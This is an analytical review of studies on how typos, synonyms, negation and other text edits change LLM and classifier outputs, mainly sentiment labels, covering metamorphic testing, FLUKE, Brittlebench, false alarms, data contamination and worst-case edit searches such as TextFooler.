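Two of these researchers later came to a similar view of the example. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025), they use the same garbled text to illustrate what they call a false-error test case, which reduces confidence in the results. Their remedy is to multiply the ASR by the embedding similarity between the original and edited texts:

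score = ASR × similarity of the edited text to the original

In one illustration, a mild edit with an ASR of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. An edit that garbles the text has a higher ASR of 0.68, but its similarity is only 0.11, so it scores 0.07. The mild edit ranks higher even though it causes fewer failures.

This penalises gibberish but does little about fluent edits that reverse a text's meaning. If a program looking for a synonym of "good" inserts a word that makes the review negative, the model should change its label, and the embedding similarity may stay high. The bad edit then does well on both parts of the score.

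The score also treats very small edits oddly. Its similarity function comes from the 2023 framework, where Hyun and colleagues set it to zero for any edited text with a similarity of 0.98 or more. They did this to catch cases where an LLM had returned the text unedited. But one typo in a long news article might also leave the similarity above 0.98, and the typo would then score zero even if it changed the summary. Such typos are probably among the most common errors in real documents.

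### Searching for the most disruptive kinds of edit

Hyun, Ali and Babar used this score to look for a small set of relations that would cause many failures in sentiment analysis and summarisation while using few tokens. Running every relation on every text uses many tokens, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly if several edits can go into the same text. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, both since superseded, on Amazon reviews and ABC news stories.

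Their search used genetic algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions in a way loosely modelled on evolution. Each candidate was a group of 3 to 30 relations, each of which applied one to four edits to a text. The search began with 100 random groups. It ran the model on 50 texts drawn at random from a collection of 600 and calculated each group's average score and token use. It then kept the better groups, exchanged parts between them, and made random changes, such as adding a relation or splitting a combination of edits in two. The researchers repeated this cycle up to 1,200 times per run, with 30 runs for each algorithm.

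All four genetic algorithms found better groups than a purely random search. MOEA/D had the best results on the combined measure but was the slowest. A sentiment run took about 12 to 18 hours with MOEA/D, compared with 3.5 to 6.4 hours with the others.

Overall, Gemini's scores were 8.93% lower than Llama's, which the researchers interpret as greater resilience. The scores depend on both how many failures occurred and how heavily the texts were altered, so a score of 0.29 could come from many failures on heavily altered texts or fewer failures on lightly altered ones. The search also ran separately for each model, so the two sets of scores come from different edits. If Llama scored 0.30, Gemini's score would be about 0.27 if the 8.93% is a relative difference and 0.21 if it is absolute. Gemini may have been somewhat more stable, but the 8.93% doesn't measure the difference in the share of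 changed labels or summaries, and it can't show how many of a company's reviews would get a different label from either model.

Three kinds of edit turned up in the top 20 groups from every algorithm, for both tasks and both models:

- Replacing letters with digits, as in "m33t" for "meet".
- Adding random words.
- Replacing words with synonyms.

The researchers call these "silver bullet" relations and recommend testing them first. Replacing letters with digits is the most convincing of the three, since most people can still read "m33t". A random word may be harmless or may change what the sentence means, and earlier studies found that many automatic synonym replacements were not synonyms. The failures recorded for these two edits may therefore include many correct responses to a text whose meaning changed. The score would not reliably remove these cases, for the reasons above.

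Many of the groups also contained edits meant to change the meaning, such as replacing words with antonyms. If a combination includes both an antonym and a typo, it is unclear whether the output should change. Hyun, Ali and Babar decided whether it should by measuring the similarity between the original and edited texts, so the same imperfect similarity measure influenced both the scores and what counted as a failure.

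### How many reported failures are real

Cho and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests and, unlike the earlier studies, checked a sample of the failures by hand. They searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, none of them published before 2018. They catalogued 191 relations from these papers, including 32 for sentiment analysis, 20 of which come from a single paper, and 17 for summarisation. Some relations use more inventive edits than typos and synonyms. For example, swapping "although" and "but" should leave the sentiment unchanged, and adding positive sentences one by one should make it gradually more positive.

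The researchers ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106), Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a model built on Mixtral 8x7B. They drew 1,000 texts for each of four tasks: sentiment analysis, question answering, relation extraction (finding how two people or things in a text are related) and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). The tasks did not include summarisation. They ran about 560,000 tests in total, and the average failure rate was 18%, with 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes.

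The table gives the failure rates for some of the relations that they applied to all four tasks.

| Edit | Required output | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 10% |
| Changed capitals | Same | 10% |
| Digits for letters | Same | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Keyboard mistakes | Same | 21% |
| Antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Added negation | Different | 27% |
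| Keywords removed | Different | 39% |

The relation in the first row makes no edit and only requires the model to give the same output twice. It failed in 10% of 11,206 tests, so changing capitals and digits caused hardly any more failures than leaving the text alone. Even for paraphrases, run-to-run variation might account for more than half of the failures. The comparison is rough because the four tasks contributed different numbers of tests to different rows, but the 18% average clearly overstates the effect of the edits.

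The result for digits also conflicts with the search study, which found this edit among the most disruptive, even though both studies included Llama 3.1 70B. The studies used different tasks and definitions of failure, and their programs may have replaced different numbers of letters. An edit's rank in one study does not seem to predict its rank in another.

Cho and colleagues do not regard run-to-run variation as a major concern. They reran the 99,099 tests that had failed, so that each had ten runs in total. Of these tests, 62% failed in at least six runs, and 28% failed in all ten. Many failures are therefore repeatable, but more than a third of the tests failed in half of their runs or fewer. The researchers did not rerun the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed in another run.

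#### The results for sentiment

For sentiment, the failure rate was 25% across 75,424 tests. The texts were film reviews from the standard SST-2 dataset, averaging 19 words each. The models gave numerical scores instead of labels, and *LLMORPH* counts a failure when two scores differ by more than 0.1, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the sentiment flipped. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change from 0.90 to 0.75 would count as a failure, although both scores are clearly positive. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "great" with "superb" may reasonably raise a sentiment score.

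The 25% also includes relations that require the score to change. Three of them applied only to sentiment and required it to become stronger. The failure rate was 13% when an exclamation mark replaced a full stop, 14% when emphatic adverbs were added, and 21% when nouns and adjectives appeared in capitals. Some of these failures may not be faults. Capitals often signal emphasis, but a reader might reasonably give "The FILM was GOOD" the same score as "The film was good".

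Because the dataset has labels, the researchers could also compare the broken relations with ordinary errors on the unedited texts:

| | Relation held | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Original output correct | 59% | 22% |
| Original output incorrect | 13% | 5% |

The relation broke in about 27% of the tests with a correct original output (22 out of 81) and about 28% of those with an incorrect one (5 out of 18). A broken relation was therefore almost useless as a sign that the model had misjudged the original review. The rounded shares of broken relations add up to 27%, slightly more than the reported failure rate of 25%.

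Across all four tasks, the relation broke in about 11% of tests even though the original output was correct. Labelled testing misses these faults, as Cho and colleagues say, if the tester scores only the original texts. But when an edit preserves the meaning, the original label also applies to the edited text, so a tester who has labels can score both versions. The main advantage of metamorphic testing is that it works on unlabelled texts.

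#### False alarms

To find out how many failures were genuine, the researchers picked three at random for each combination of model, task and relation and split them among three authors to check. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another. The three authors judged 62% of the failures to be real faults and the rest false alarms.

That percentage does not apply directly to the 18%. The sample gave every combination equal weight, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed often. The false-alarm rate also varied with the relation and the task, from 0% to 70% of the sampled failures, according to *LLMORPH*. Earlier metamorphic tests of other language systems had reported rates from 0% to 57%.

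Bad edits were the most common cause of false alarms. Some changed the text too much, such as a supposed misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Others changed it too little when the relation required a different output. For free-form answers, the comparison of outputs also caused false alarms. In question answering, 31% of them occurred because the similarity measure counted two answers as different when both meant "unknown". Sentiment scores had fewer such problems because numbers are easy to compare. Summaries would probably have more, since they are longer and there are more acceptable ways to write them.

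Reruns suggest that keeping only the failures that recur would increase the share of false alarms. Of the failures traced to bad edits, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. This is probably because a bad edit is still there in every run, while a real fault may depend on a narrow decision margin. Checking the edits is therefore more useful than repeating the tests.

The choice of editing program can also affect the results. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, one of the three models under test, to make the more complicated edits, such as paraphrases, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. Figures from Hyun and colleagues suggest that the concern is justified. On their measure of effectiveness, which combines ASR with the quality of the edit, PaLM's own edits scored 0.09 against PaLM, while edits from the other sources scored 0.20 to 0.22. Llama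 2's own edits scored 0.12 against Llama 2, compared with 0.26 to 0.35 for the others. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's own edits were the most effective against it.

Another possible bias would make the models look better than they are. The researchers noticed that the LLMs sometimes did surprisingly well on badly damaged texts, perhaps because they had seen the originals during training, an advantage they would not have with a new customer review.

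A real failure can also be hard to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same research group, contrasts this with ordinary software testing, where a failed test leads to a particular place in the code. A developer can reword the instruction given to an LLM or filter its outputs, but the cause of the failure may lie in the model's billions of parameters.

Metamorphic tests are better suited to comparing two versions of the same system. Cho and colleagues suggest running the same tests before and after a developer changes the model or the instruction and looking for a significant rise in failures. Many of the false alarms from bad edits would occur in both runs, so they would affect the comparison less than they affect a single failure rate.

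### Tests that require the label to change

Most of the relations in the catalogue require the output to stay the same, so a model that gave every review the same label would satisfy them. Others require the output to change.

Karanam and Bhargav (2026) used both kinds in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*. They tested DistilBERT, a small classifier trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, on a sample of about 200 short reviews, using simple programs to make the edits. DistilBERT is not an LLM, so these results do not indicate how current LLMs would perform.

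| Edit | Required label | Share of texts that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Same | 100% |
| Typos | Same | 98.5% |
| Changed word order | Same | 96.5% |
| Negation | Different | 28.5% |

The first three rows alone make the classifier seem almost perfectly robust. With 200 reviews, those percentages mean that no labels changed for synonyms, three changed for typos and seven for word order. The researchers conclude that the classifier handles word order well but is sensitive to typos. However, their scores show slightly more label changes for word order than for typos, a difference of only four reviews.

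The perfect score for synonyms may also have a trivial explanation. The program replaced only words on a prepared list. A review with none of those words would presumably have stayed the same, and a classifier like this gives identical texts the same label.

One of the printed failures shows how an equality test can count an improvement against a model. The review reads as criticism, since it describes a film whose "ambitions far exceed the abilities" of someone involved, but the classifier labelled it positive. After a typo changed "exceed" to "exced", the label became negative. The test recorded a failure, although the new label was probably correct.

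Negating the 200 reviews changed the classifier's label for only 57 of them. Karanam and Bhargav conclude that the classifier relies on words such as "good" and gives too little weight to "not". This is plausible because commercial sentiment services also did badly on some kinds of negated sentence in CheckList, where the correct answers were known.

But the edits in the newer test were often so poor that the right label is unclear. One negated review reads "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence". Another begins "it 's a not bad thing when a movie" and then complains that the movie lacks substance. In the researchers' own example, "good and entertaining" becomes "not good and entertaining", which could mean neither good nor entertaining, or entertaining but not good. A classifier may therefore have been right to keep its old label on some of these texts.

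Karanam and Bhargav also scored both of the negated reviews above incorrectly. They list them as violations because the label changed from negative to positive, but their test required the label to change under negation, so both were passes. It is unclear whether the mistake affects only the list of examples or also the 28.5% figure.

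## Experiments on sentiment labels with labelled reviews

Experiments with known labels mostly use film reviews, because large labelled collections of them have been public for more than a decade.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) is a broad set of tests that covers sentiment analysis and robustness. *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (2023) applied HELM's edits to reviews from the film website IMDB and tested ChatGPT and two other LLMs. Some of the edits should not change the label, such as misspellings, lower case, extra spaces and contractions ("don't" for "do not"). Others come from contrast sets, which contain texts with small rewrites that reverse the correct label. HELM's formatting edits are mostly cosmetic, and later tests include more of the ways people vary their wording.

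### How FLUKE edits and scores reviews

FLUKE, a 2025 framework by Otmakhova and colleagues, tests sentiment labelling by applying 17 kinds of edit to sentences from SST-2, the film review dataset that Cho and colleagues also used. Most kinds of edit have about 100 edited sentences.

GPT-4o made the edits, and a program discarded any text in which too many characters had been inserted, deleted or replaced. Annotators then accepted 93% of the rewrites in casual English and 73% of the negations, but only 50% of the edits that replaced a simple word with one built from a prefix or suffix. To catch careless annotators, the researchers mixed in control questions that showed the wrong kind of edit.

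They measure instability with a score called U:

U = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ| × 100

N is the number of sentences. For sentence i, oᵢ is 1 if the model labels the original correctly and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the same for the edited version. U is therefore the percentage of sentences on which the model went from right to wrong or wrong to right. With two possible labels and an edit that preserves the correct label, U equals the flip rate. If the edit reverses the correct label, a model that labelled the original correctly has to change its label to avoid a failure.

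The test included the three small classifiers (BERT, GPT-2 and T5), trained on SST-2, and five LLMs: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced all five LLMs. The table gives U for 13 of the 17 edits, averaged over the models in each group.

| Edit | Small classifiers | LLMs | Range among LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1–3% |
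| Spelling | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0–6% |
| Capitals | 2.0% | 2.8% | 0–7% |
| Extra word joined by "and" or "or" | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0–3% |
| Old-fashioned words | 4.3% | 3.0% | 0–8% |
| Synonyms and other replacements | 5.7% | 3.2% | 1–5% |
| Casual English | 7.7% | 4.2% | 2–7% |
| Singlish | 9.1% | 4.9% | 3–7% |
| Two people or things swapped | 6.5% | 5.1% | 5–8% |
| Active to passive | 9.3% | 5.2% | 3–10% |
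| Names and cultural references | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4–9% |
| Added opinion | 15.7% | 13.2% | 10–16% |
| Negation | 22.9% | 16.9% | 16–18% |

With 100 sentences, one changed label moves a model's score by one point, so most differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret. The last two rows are clearly higher than the rest. Both involve edits that can change a review's sentiment, and the models' failures on them are harder to judge than failures on typos.

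### Typos

The spelling test adds, drops or swaps a letter, as in "fantstic". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 had no failures in 100 sentences, Llama had three and Claude had six. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0 to 0 for the perfect scores, which is too narrow, because a model that fails on 3% of sentences would still have no failures in 100 about one time in twenty.

Otmakhova and colleagues did not subtract run-to-run variation, but it was probably very low on these short sentences, at least for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Both models ran at a temperature of 1 and still had no failures in the spelling test.

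*Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) reports much worse results from an earlier test of ChatGPT. Typos cut accuracy from 89.4% to 76.4% on Amazon reviews and from 80.7% to 61.3% on film reviews from SST, the collection behind SST-2. ChatGPT may have been less stable than the later models. However, the edits may also have been chosen because they cause errors, which is what "adversarial", the study's term for its edited texts, usually implies. The sample may also have been small. Getting 25 and 19 labels right out of 31 would give the film review percentages, although a larger sample could give the same ones.

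There is less evidence on how LLMs label reviews with many typos. Someone typing quickly on a phone may make five mistakes in a sentence, and FLUKE's results for one misspelling do not show how LLMs would label such a review.

### Synonyms and rewording

Replacing words changed the outcome for 1% to 5% of sentences, depending on the LLM. This test combines synonyms with broader or narrower terms, idioms and invented words, so the rate for ordinary synonyms alone is unknown. An invented word could be more likely than a synonym to change the outcome if it replaced the only word that expressed an opinion.

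Larger rewrites caused somewhat more failures. The average for LLMs was 4.2% for casual English, 4.9% for Singlish and 5.2% for the change from active to passive voice. The researchers conclude that fluent rewording generally affects models more than corrupted spelling does. The averages for sentiment fit this conclusion, but the edits also differ in size, since a spelling edit alters one word and a rewrite in Singlish may alter nearly all of them.

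Changing names had a larger effect than most of the rewording. This test replaces names and places with ones from regions that are probably rare in training data, and ordinary nouns with local equivalents. For example, in a sentence from outside sentiment analysis, "The bat hit the ball" becomes "The lakau hit the polo". LLMs failed on 7.2% of the edited film reviews, and the small classifiers on 4.0%. If changing a director's name from Anna to Dongxin changes the label, the model treats equivalent reviews differently. But some of these edits also replace familiar words with unfamiliar ones, and the published averages do not separate the two effects.

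The tests may also overstate how stable LLMs would be on text from real customers. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites, and text from one LLM may be easier for other LLMs to interpret than a person's own rewording. Otmakhova and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o did better on the kinds of edit it was good at making and found no significant correlation, but this does not rule out the possibility that LLMs interpret machine-written text more easily in general.

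### Word and sentence order

Researchers have hardly tested whether reordering changes the sentiment labels that LLMs produce. FLUKE's closest test swaps two people or things in a sentence, as in "Bob sued Bill" and "Bill sued Bob". Four of the five LLMs each failed on 4.5% of these sentences, and Claude failed on 7.6%. The test used only about 66 sentences, so 4.5% is three failures. The swap also changes the sentence's meaning, so these results are weak evidence about reordering that preserves meaning.

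The nearest direct evidence comes from intent classification, which means working out what a user wants from a short request. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 requests. Randomly swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points among the 28 models that were reasonably accurate on clean text. Typos lowered it more, and lower case had no measurable effect. Sentiment labels might be even less sensitive to word order, since "boring" suggests a negative review wherever it appears. But a swap that moves "not" from one adjective to another could reverse the label.

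Testing the effect of sentence order requires reviews longer than those in SST-2, which consists of single sentences and fragments. A review that lists several faults and ends "but I loved it" may seem less favourable if that verdict moves to the beginning and the faults come last. People would need to label both versions, because the right label might change too.

### Added words and sentences

FLUKE also has no test that adds an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the reviewer's sister in Leeds. It does test adding a word with "and" or "or", as in "excessive hunting and poaching", and each LLM failed on at most 3% of those sentences. The added word is usually related to the original text, so this test is a weak substitute for adding irrelevant text.

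Adding an opinion had a much larger effect. The LLMs failed on 10% to 16% of sentences after GPT-4o inserted a word or phrase that expresses an attitude. An example of this kind of edit is adding "coldly" to produce "She coldly turns her down". Otmakhova and colleagues interpret this as models being misled by an extra opinion in a sentence that already had one.

Another possible explanation is that some of these edits changed the correct label. If "a charming film" becomes "a charming but exhausting film", a model that changes its answer may be right. The second round of annotation, in which people label the edited text, should catch such cases, but the paper reports its results for only one sentiment test, negation. It is unclear how thoroughly annotators relabelled the sentences with added opinions, so the failure rate could include some correct responses.

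### Negation

Negation caused the most failures for seven of the eight models (Llama did slightly worse on added opinions). FLUKE uses several forms of negation, only some of which reverse the meaning. In "They were afraid of the robots", for example, "afraid" can become "not afraid", "seldom afraid", "fearless" or "not unafraid".

In FLUKE's negation test for sentiment, annotators found that negation changed the correct label in 53% of cases. A perfect model would keep its label in the other 47%. A rule that always requires the label to change, such as the one Karanam and Bhargav applied to DistilBERT, would therefore count about half of the correct answers in this test as failures.

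LLMs still failed on about one sentence in six, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. In FLUKE's test on school mathematics problems, by contrast, negation led to failures on 7% to 9% of problems for the reasoning models and 15% to 18% for the rest. Working through a problem step by step may help a model detect that "not" changes a calculation. In a film review, the difficulty may be deciding how much a phrase such as "not the funniest" counts against the film, and extra reasoning may not settle that.

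*Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) used larger edits to reverse the sentiment of informal messages, some of which mix English with other languages. GPT-4 changed the words, tone and emoji that carried the sentiment, and several LLMs then labelled the edited messages. Phi-4 did badly on the messages that GPT-4 had made positive, and other models often gave fluent but incorrect explanations. GPT-4 also tended to translate local expressions into English or standard Swahili, so a lower score on the edited messages could come from the translation or from the reversed sentiment.

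### LLMs compared with smaller classifiers

Averaged over all 17 edits, U was 5.0% for the LLMs and 6.5% for the small classifiers. This advantage is modest, and not every LLM had it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average of all eight models, at 8.0%, and GPT-5 had the lowest, at 3.6%. A company that replaced a trained BERT classifier (6.5%) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet might therefore have got less stable labels.

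The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on other sentences from the same dataset. They might do worse on reviews of other subjects, such as kettles, while an LLM that needs no special training might be less affected by the change. FLUKE's sentiment test includes only film reviews, so it cannot show whether this is true.

Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, report that LLMs are quite robust to noisy text. They applied one to five kinds of edit to 1,000 IMDB reviews and measured the embedding similarity between the original and edited versions, but did not test sentiment labels. The table gives the average similarity out of 100.

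| Source of the embedding | One kind of edit | Five kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 98 | 94 |
| LLaMA | 83 | 70 |
| BERT | 99 | 95 |

BERT was as stable as the OpenAI model, so these results do not show that LLMs handle noise better than older models. Singh and colleagues also discarded texts that had lost too much of their original vocabulary, which would have removed some of the hardest cases.

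High similarity is not always a good sign either, because the researchers' edits included replacing words with antonyms, which can reverse a review's sentiment. LLaMA's low scores are also difficult to interpret. Its similarity on other, shorter texts rose by 54% when they combined up to ten sentences before processing them, so how the embeddings were produced may have caused much of the apparent instability. Testing whether any of these models gives stable sentiment labels would require collecting labels from them.

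### Why Brittlebench finds larger effects

FLUKE's low failure rates for typos seem to conflict with a broader test of newer models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited questions from six multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, none of which involves sentiment. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from any edit in each category for five of the eight models in the main comparison.

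| Model | Word-level edits | Characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits, such as typos, missing common words and irregular spaces, reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy nearly as much as that of the open-weight models, even though Claude was more accurate than most of them on clean questions. Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, affected Claude and Llama 3.3 70B about equally. Claude was much less sensitive to extra characters around the prompt. The paper's headline loss of about 21% is for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the main comparison, with five quotation marks at each end of the prompt.

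Paraphrase did little harm except to GPT-5. GPT-5 also lost between 3.6 and 4.8 points from adding spaces around punctuation, splitting words, adding a persona and several other edits. Its loss from paraphrase may therefore come more from a general drop whenever the question changed than from a particular difficulty with rewording. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and ran each version of a question only once, so they could not separate the effect of an edit from run-to-run variation.

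#### The amount of noise

*Brittlebench*'s typo test changes a text much more than FLUKE's spelling test, which makes a minimal change. By default, *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, so a 19-word film review, the average length in Cho and colleagues' sample, would have typos in about nine or ten words.

Results for GPT-4o on the same collection of school mathematics problems suggest how much the number of typos matters. In FLUKE, a spelling edit changed whether GPT-4o's answer was correct on 1% of problems. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), which used a typo rate of 0.1, letter swaps lowered its accuracy from 85% to 67%. Both tests used about 100 problems, but the samples and prompts may have differed. Even so, the number of typos is a likelier explanation than chance for a gap this large.

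Romanou and colleagues checked that their edits left enough information to answer the question. An LLM judge found five failures in 2,400 examples of the four riskiest edits, and people agreed with most of its decisions on a smaller sample. This standard is less demanding than FLUKE's check that the text is fluent and contains only the intended edit, since an answerable question can still be unpleasant to read.

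#### The task

Sentiment is often easier to recover from damaged text than the answer to a question. A negative review may call a film "dull", "slow" and "a waste of time", so if "dull" has a typo, the other two phrases still show that the review is negative. The answer to a chemistry question may depend on one word or symbol.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) supports this explanation. A 10% typo rate hardly changed the Qwen models' performance on another classification task, judging whether one sentence followed from another. Typos caused larger losses on multi-step mathematics problems.

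How hard a task is for people does not reliably predict how stable a model's answers will be. With FLUKE's light edits, the LLMs' average U was 2.9% on school mathematics and 5.0% on sentiment. The sets of edits were not identical, but typos also caused fewer failures in mathematics. A clearly worded sum has one right answer, even if it takes several steps, while a lukewarm film review may be close to the boundary between positive and negative. The task therefore affects stability in at least two ways, through how much evidence an edit destroys and how many texts were borderline to begin with.

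#### The part of the prompt

FLUKE's sentiment test edits only the review, not the instruction. *Brittlebench* edits the question the model has to answer, and some of its edits surround the whole prompt. Damaging the question can make the task unclear, which damaging a review usually doesn't do.

FLUKE also tests edits to instructions, such as a request for a letter with a certain number of paragraphs. The average U for LLMs on this test was 10.5%, twice as high as for sentiment. Spelling edits alone caused failures in 5.8% of cases. The higher average fits the idea that models are more sensitive to changes in an instruction than in the material it applies to, although writing a letter that meets exact conditions is also harder than choosing one of two labels.

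#### The measure

The figures for word-level edits in *Brittlebench* are for the most harmful of six edits. For Claude Opus 4.5, that was adding irregular runs of spaces. Typos lowered its score by 4.3 points, and splitting or merging words lowered it by about 1.9. The result for typos is a better measure of the effect of ordinary typing mistakes than the category's worst result.

The losses in *Brittlebench* are also accuracy drops, while FLUKE counts changes in both directions. Accuracy drops can be much smaller than flip rates. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each changed about 19.5% of their answers but lost only 6 and 8 points of accuracy. The gap between *Brittlebench* and FLUKE is therefore larger than it looks.

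*Brittlebench* also reports what share of the variation in correct answers comes from edits:

brittleness = variation within items ÷ total variation

An item is one question in all its versions. Brittleness is zero if the model gets each item either right in every version or wrong in every version. The paper reports brittleness of roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

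These values can be high even when a model makes few errors, if most of those errors depend on wording. Suppose a model labels 100 reviews in ten versions each. It gets 90 reviews right in every version and the other ten right in half of their versions. Overall accuracy is 95%, and the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The variance within items is 0.25 for each of the ten unstable reviews and zero for the others, an average of 0.025. Brittleness is 0.025 ÷ 0.0475, or 53%, although the labels of 90 reviews never changed.

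#### What carries over to sentiment

The results in *Brittlebench* make it unlikely that newer and more accurate models are immune to heavy noise, although the exact losses do not apply to sentiment labels. They also give a reason to test several models on edited text before choosing one, because a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Similarly, in the study of intent classification, the model with the highest accuracy on clean requests lost nearly nine times as much accuracy from typos as a newer model from the same family.

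Research preprints seem to include no sentiment test of this kind on a model released in 2026. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tests GPT-5.4, but on general questions and mathematics. Keyboard mistakes lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 9.3 points in standard mode and 14.7 points with more reasoning, compared with 8.0 points for GPT-4o. Although GPT-5 did well on sentiment with light edits, these results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that small edits no longer change the latest models' sentiment labels.

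### Reviews that the models may have seen

SST-2 is based on a collection from 2013, and the IMDB dataset dates from 2011. Both have circulated widely online, so LLMs may have been trained on the reviews and their labels. Otmakhova and colleagues used sentences from the test portion of SST-2, which the small classifiers had not been trained on. An LLM's training data may still include these sentences, because its developers may have collected the whole dataset from the web.

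*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how misleading such overlap can be. The researchers deliberately overfitted small BART models to public tests from HELM. On a set of medical questions, these models scored between 84% and 89%, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, despite lacking comparable general ability. A high score on a public test is therefore weak evidence of ability if the model has trained on the answers. The experiment does not show that any commercial LLM has memorised film reviews.

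The effect on tests with small edits could go either way:

- A model may recognise a familiar review despite a typo and recall its label. Its labels would then seem more stable than they would be on new reviews.
- A typo may prevent the model from recognising the review. If the model got the original right only by recalling the label, the test would blame the typo for an error that the model would have made on any similar new review.
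- After a negation, the model may recall the old label when the right label has changed. This would make it seem worse at negation than it is on unfamiliar text.

Otmakhova and colleagues suspect the last of these in their mathematics test, where models sometimes failed to account for a reversed condition. For sentiment, they did not separate familiar reviews from unfamiliar ones. A simple check would be to repeat the test on labelled reviews written after the model's training data ended. If the failure rates stayed the same, overlap would be a less serious concern.

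### Ambiguous reviews

Some reviews have no obvious label. FLUKE's instructions to annotators describe the sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as a bit vague but classify it as negative. A reader could reasonably think the reviewer liked the film and merely preferred another one, so a positive label counts as an error on the test but isn't clear evidence that the model misread the review.

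Dropping the edited sentences that annotators labelled neutral removes some of the worst cases but not all of them. Agreement between annotators on the negated film reviews was 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed, so the majority label for some sentences is uncertain.

The five LLMs' failure rates for negation were all between 16% and 18%, while their rates for spelling ranged from 0% to 6%. The negation rates could be this close because the same 15 or so ambiguous sentences caused most of the failures. If each model failed on different sentences, the models are more likely to be the problem. The published averages do not show which sentences caused the failures. Even if the sentences were the same, all five models could share a real weakness with negation, so a person would have to read the sentences to decide.

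People also sometimes change their sentiment labels after small edits. The annotators in *Double Perturbation* did so on 15% of the original sentences after a synonym swap, while the LLMs in FLUKE switched between right and wrong labels on about 3% of sentences after word replacements. The sentences and methods differ, so this does not prove that LLMs are more consistent than people. But the results suggest that a failure rate of a few per cent may be close to the limit of what these labels can measure.

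Dropping neutral sentences also makes the test easier than ordinary use. Customers write many mixed reviews, such as one that praises a kettle but complains about its delivery. A model with a small decision margin on such reviews may change its label after a typo that would have no effect on a clear complaint. Researchers could measure this by having several people label each review before and after the edit, then reporting the model's flip rates separately for reviews on which the labellers all agreed and those on which they did not.

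## Edits searched for to cause the most damage

Most experiments described so far make one edit to a text and record whether the output changes. In a worst-case test, a program tries many edits to the same text and keeps one that changes the output (a targeted edit). Pruthi and colleagues tested typos this way in 2019. Hyun, Ali and Babar used a genetic search to look for damaging types of edit, whereas the tests below mostly look for a damaging edit to each text.

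### Average and worst cases

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 reviews and a program that can edit each one in 100 ways without changing its meaning, for a total of 100,000 possible edits. A model gives the same label after 97% of these edits, so the other 3,000 are damaging. If the researcher tests one random edit per review, about 30 labels will change, and the model will seem stable.

The result of a worst-case test depends on how those 3,000 edits are spread across the reviews. If 600 reviews have five damaging edits each, a thorough search will find one for 60% of the reviews. If 30 borderline reviews have 100 each, it will find one for only 3%. The random test gives about the same result in both cases.

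The random test is more relevant to a company concerned about its customers' typos, because customers don't choose their typos to mislead a model. The worst-case figure matters more when someone gains from a wrong label and can try many versions of a text. It measures the share of texts for which a damaging edit exists, but not how often that edit would occur by accident.

The number of possible edits grows quickly when the search can change several words. A 20-word review with five substitutes for each word has 100 versions with one word changed and 142,500 with three. Trying them all would take too long, so search programs concentrate on the words that seem to matter most.

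### How a search works

TextFooler is a well-known example, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed for text classifiers. It looks for an edited text x′ that meets two conditions:

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

F is the model's label, Sim is a similarity score, and ε is the lowest similarity allowed. TextFooler first removes each word in turn to measure its influence on the model's prediction. Starting with the most influential word, it then tries substitutes with similar meanings, rejecting those that change the text too much, until the label changes.

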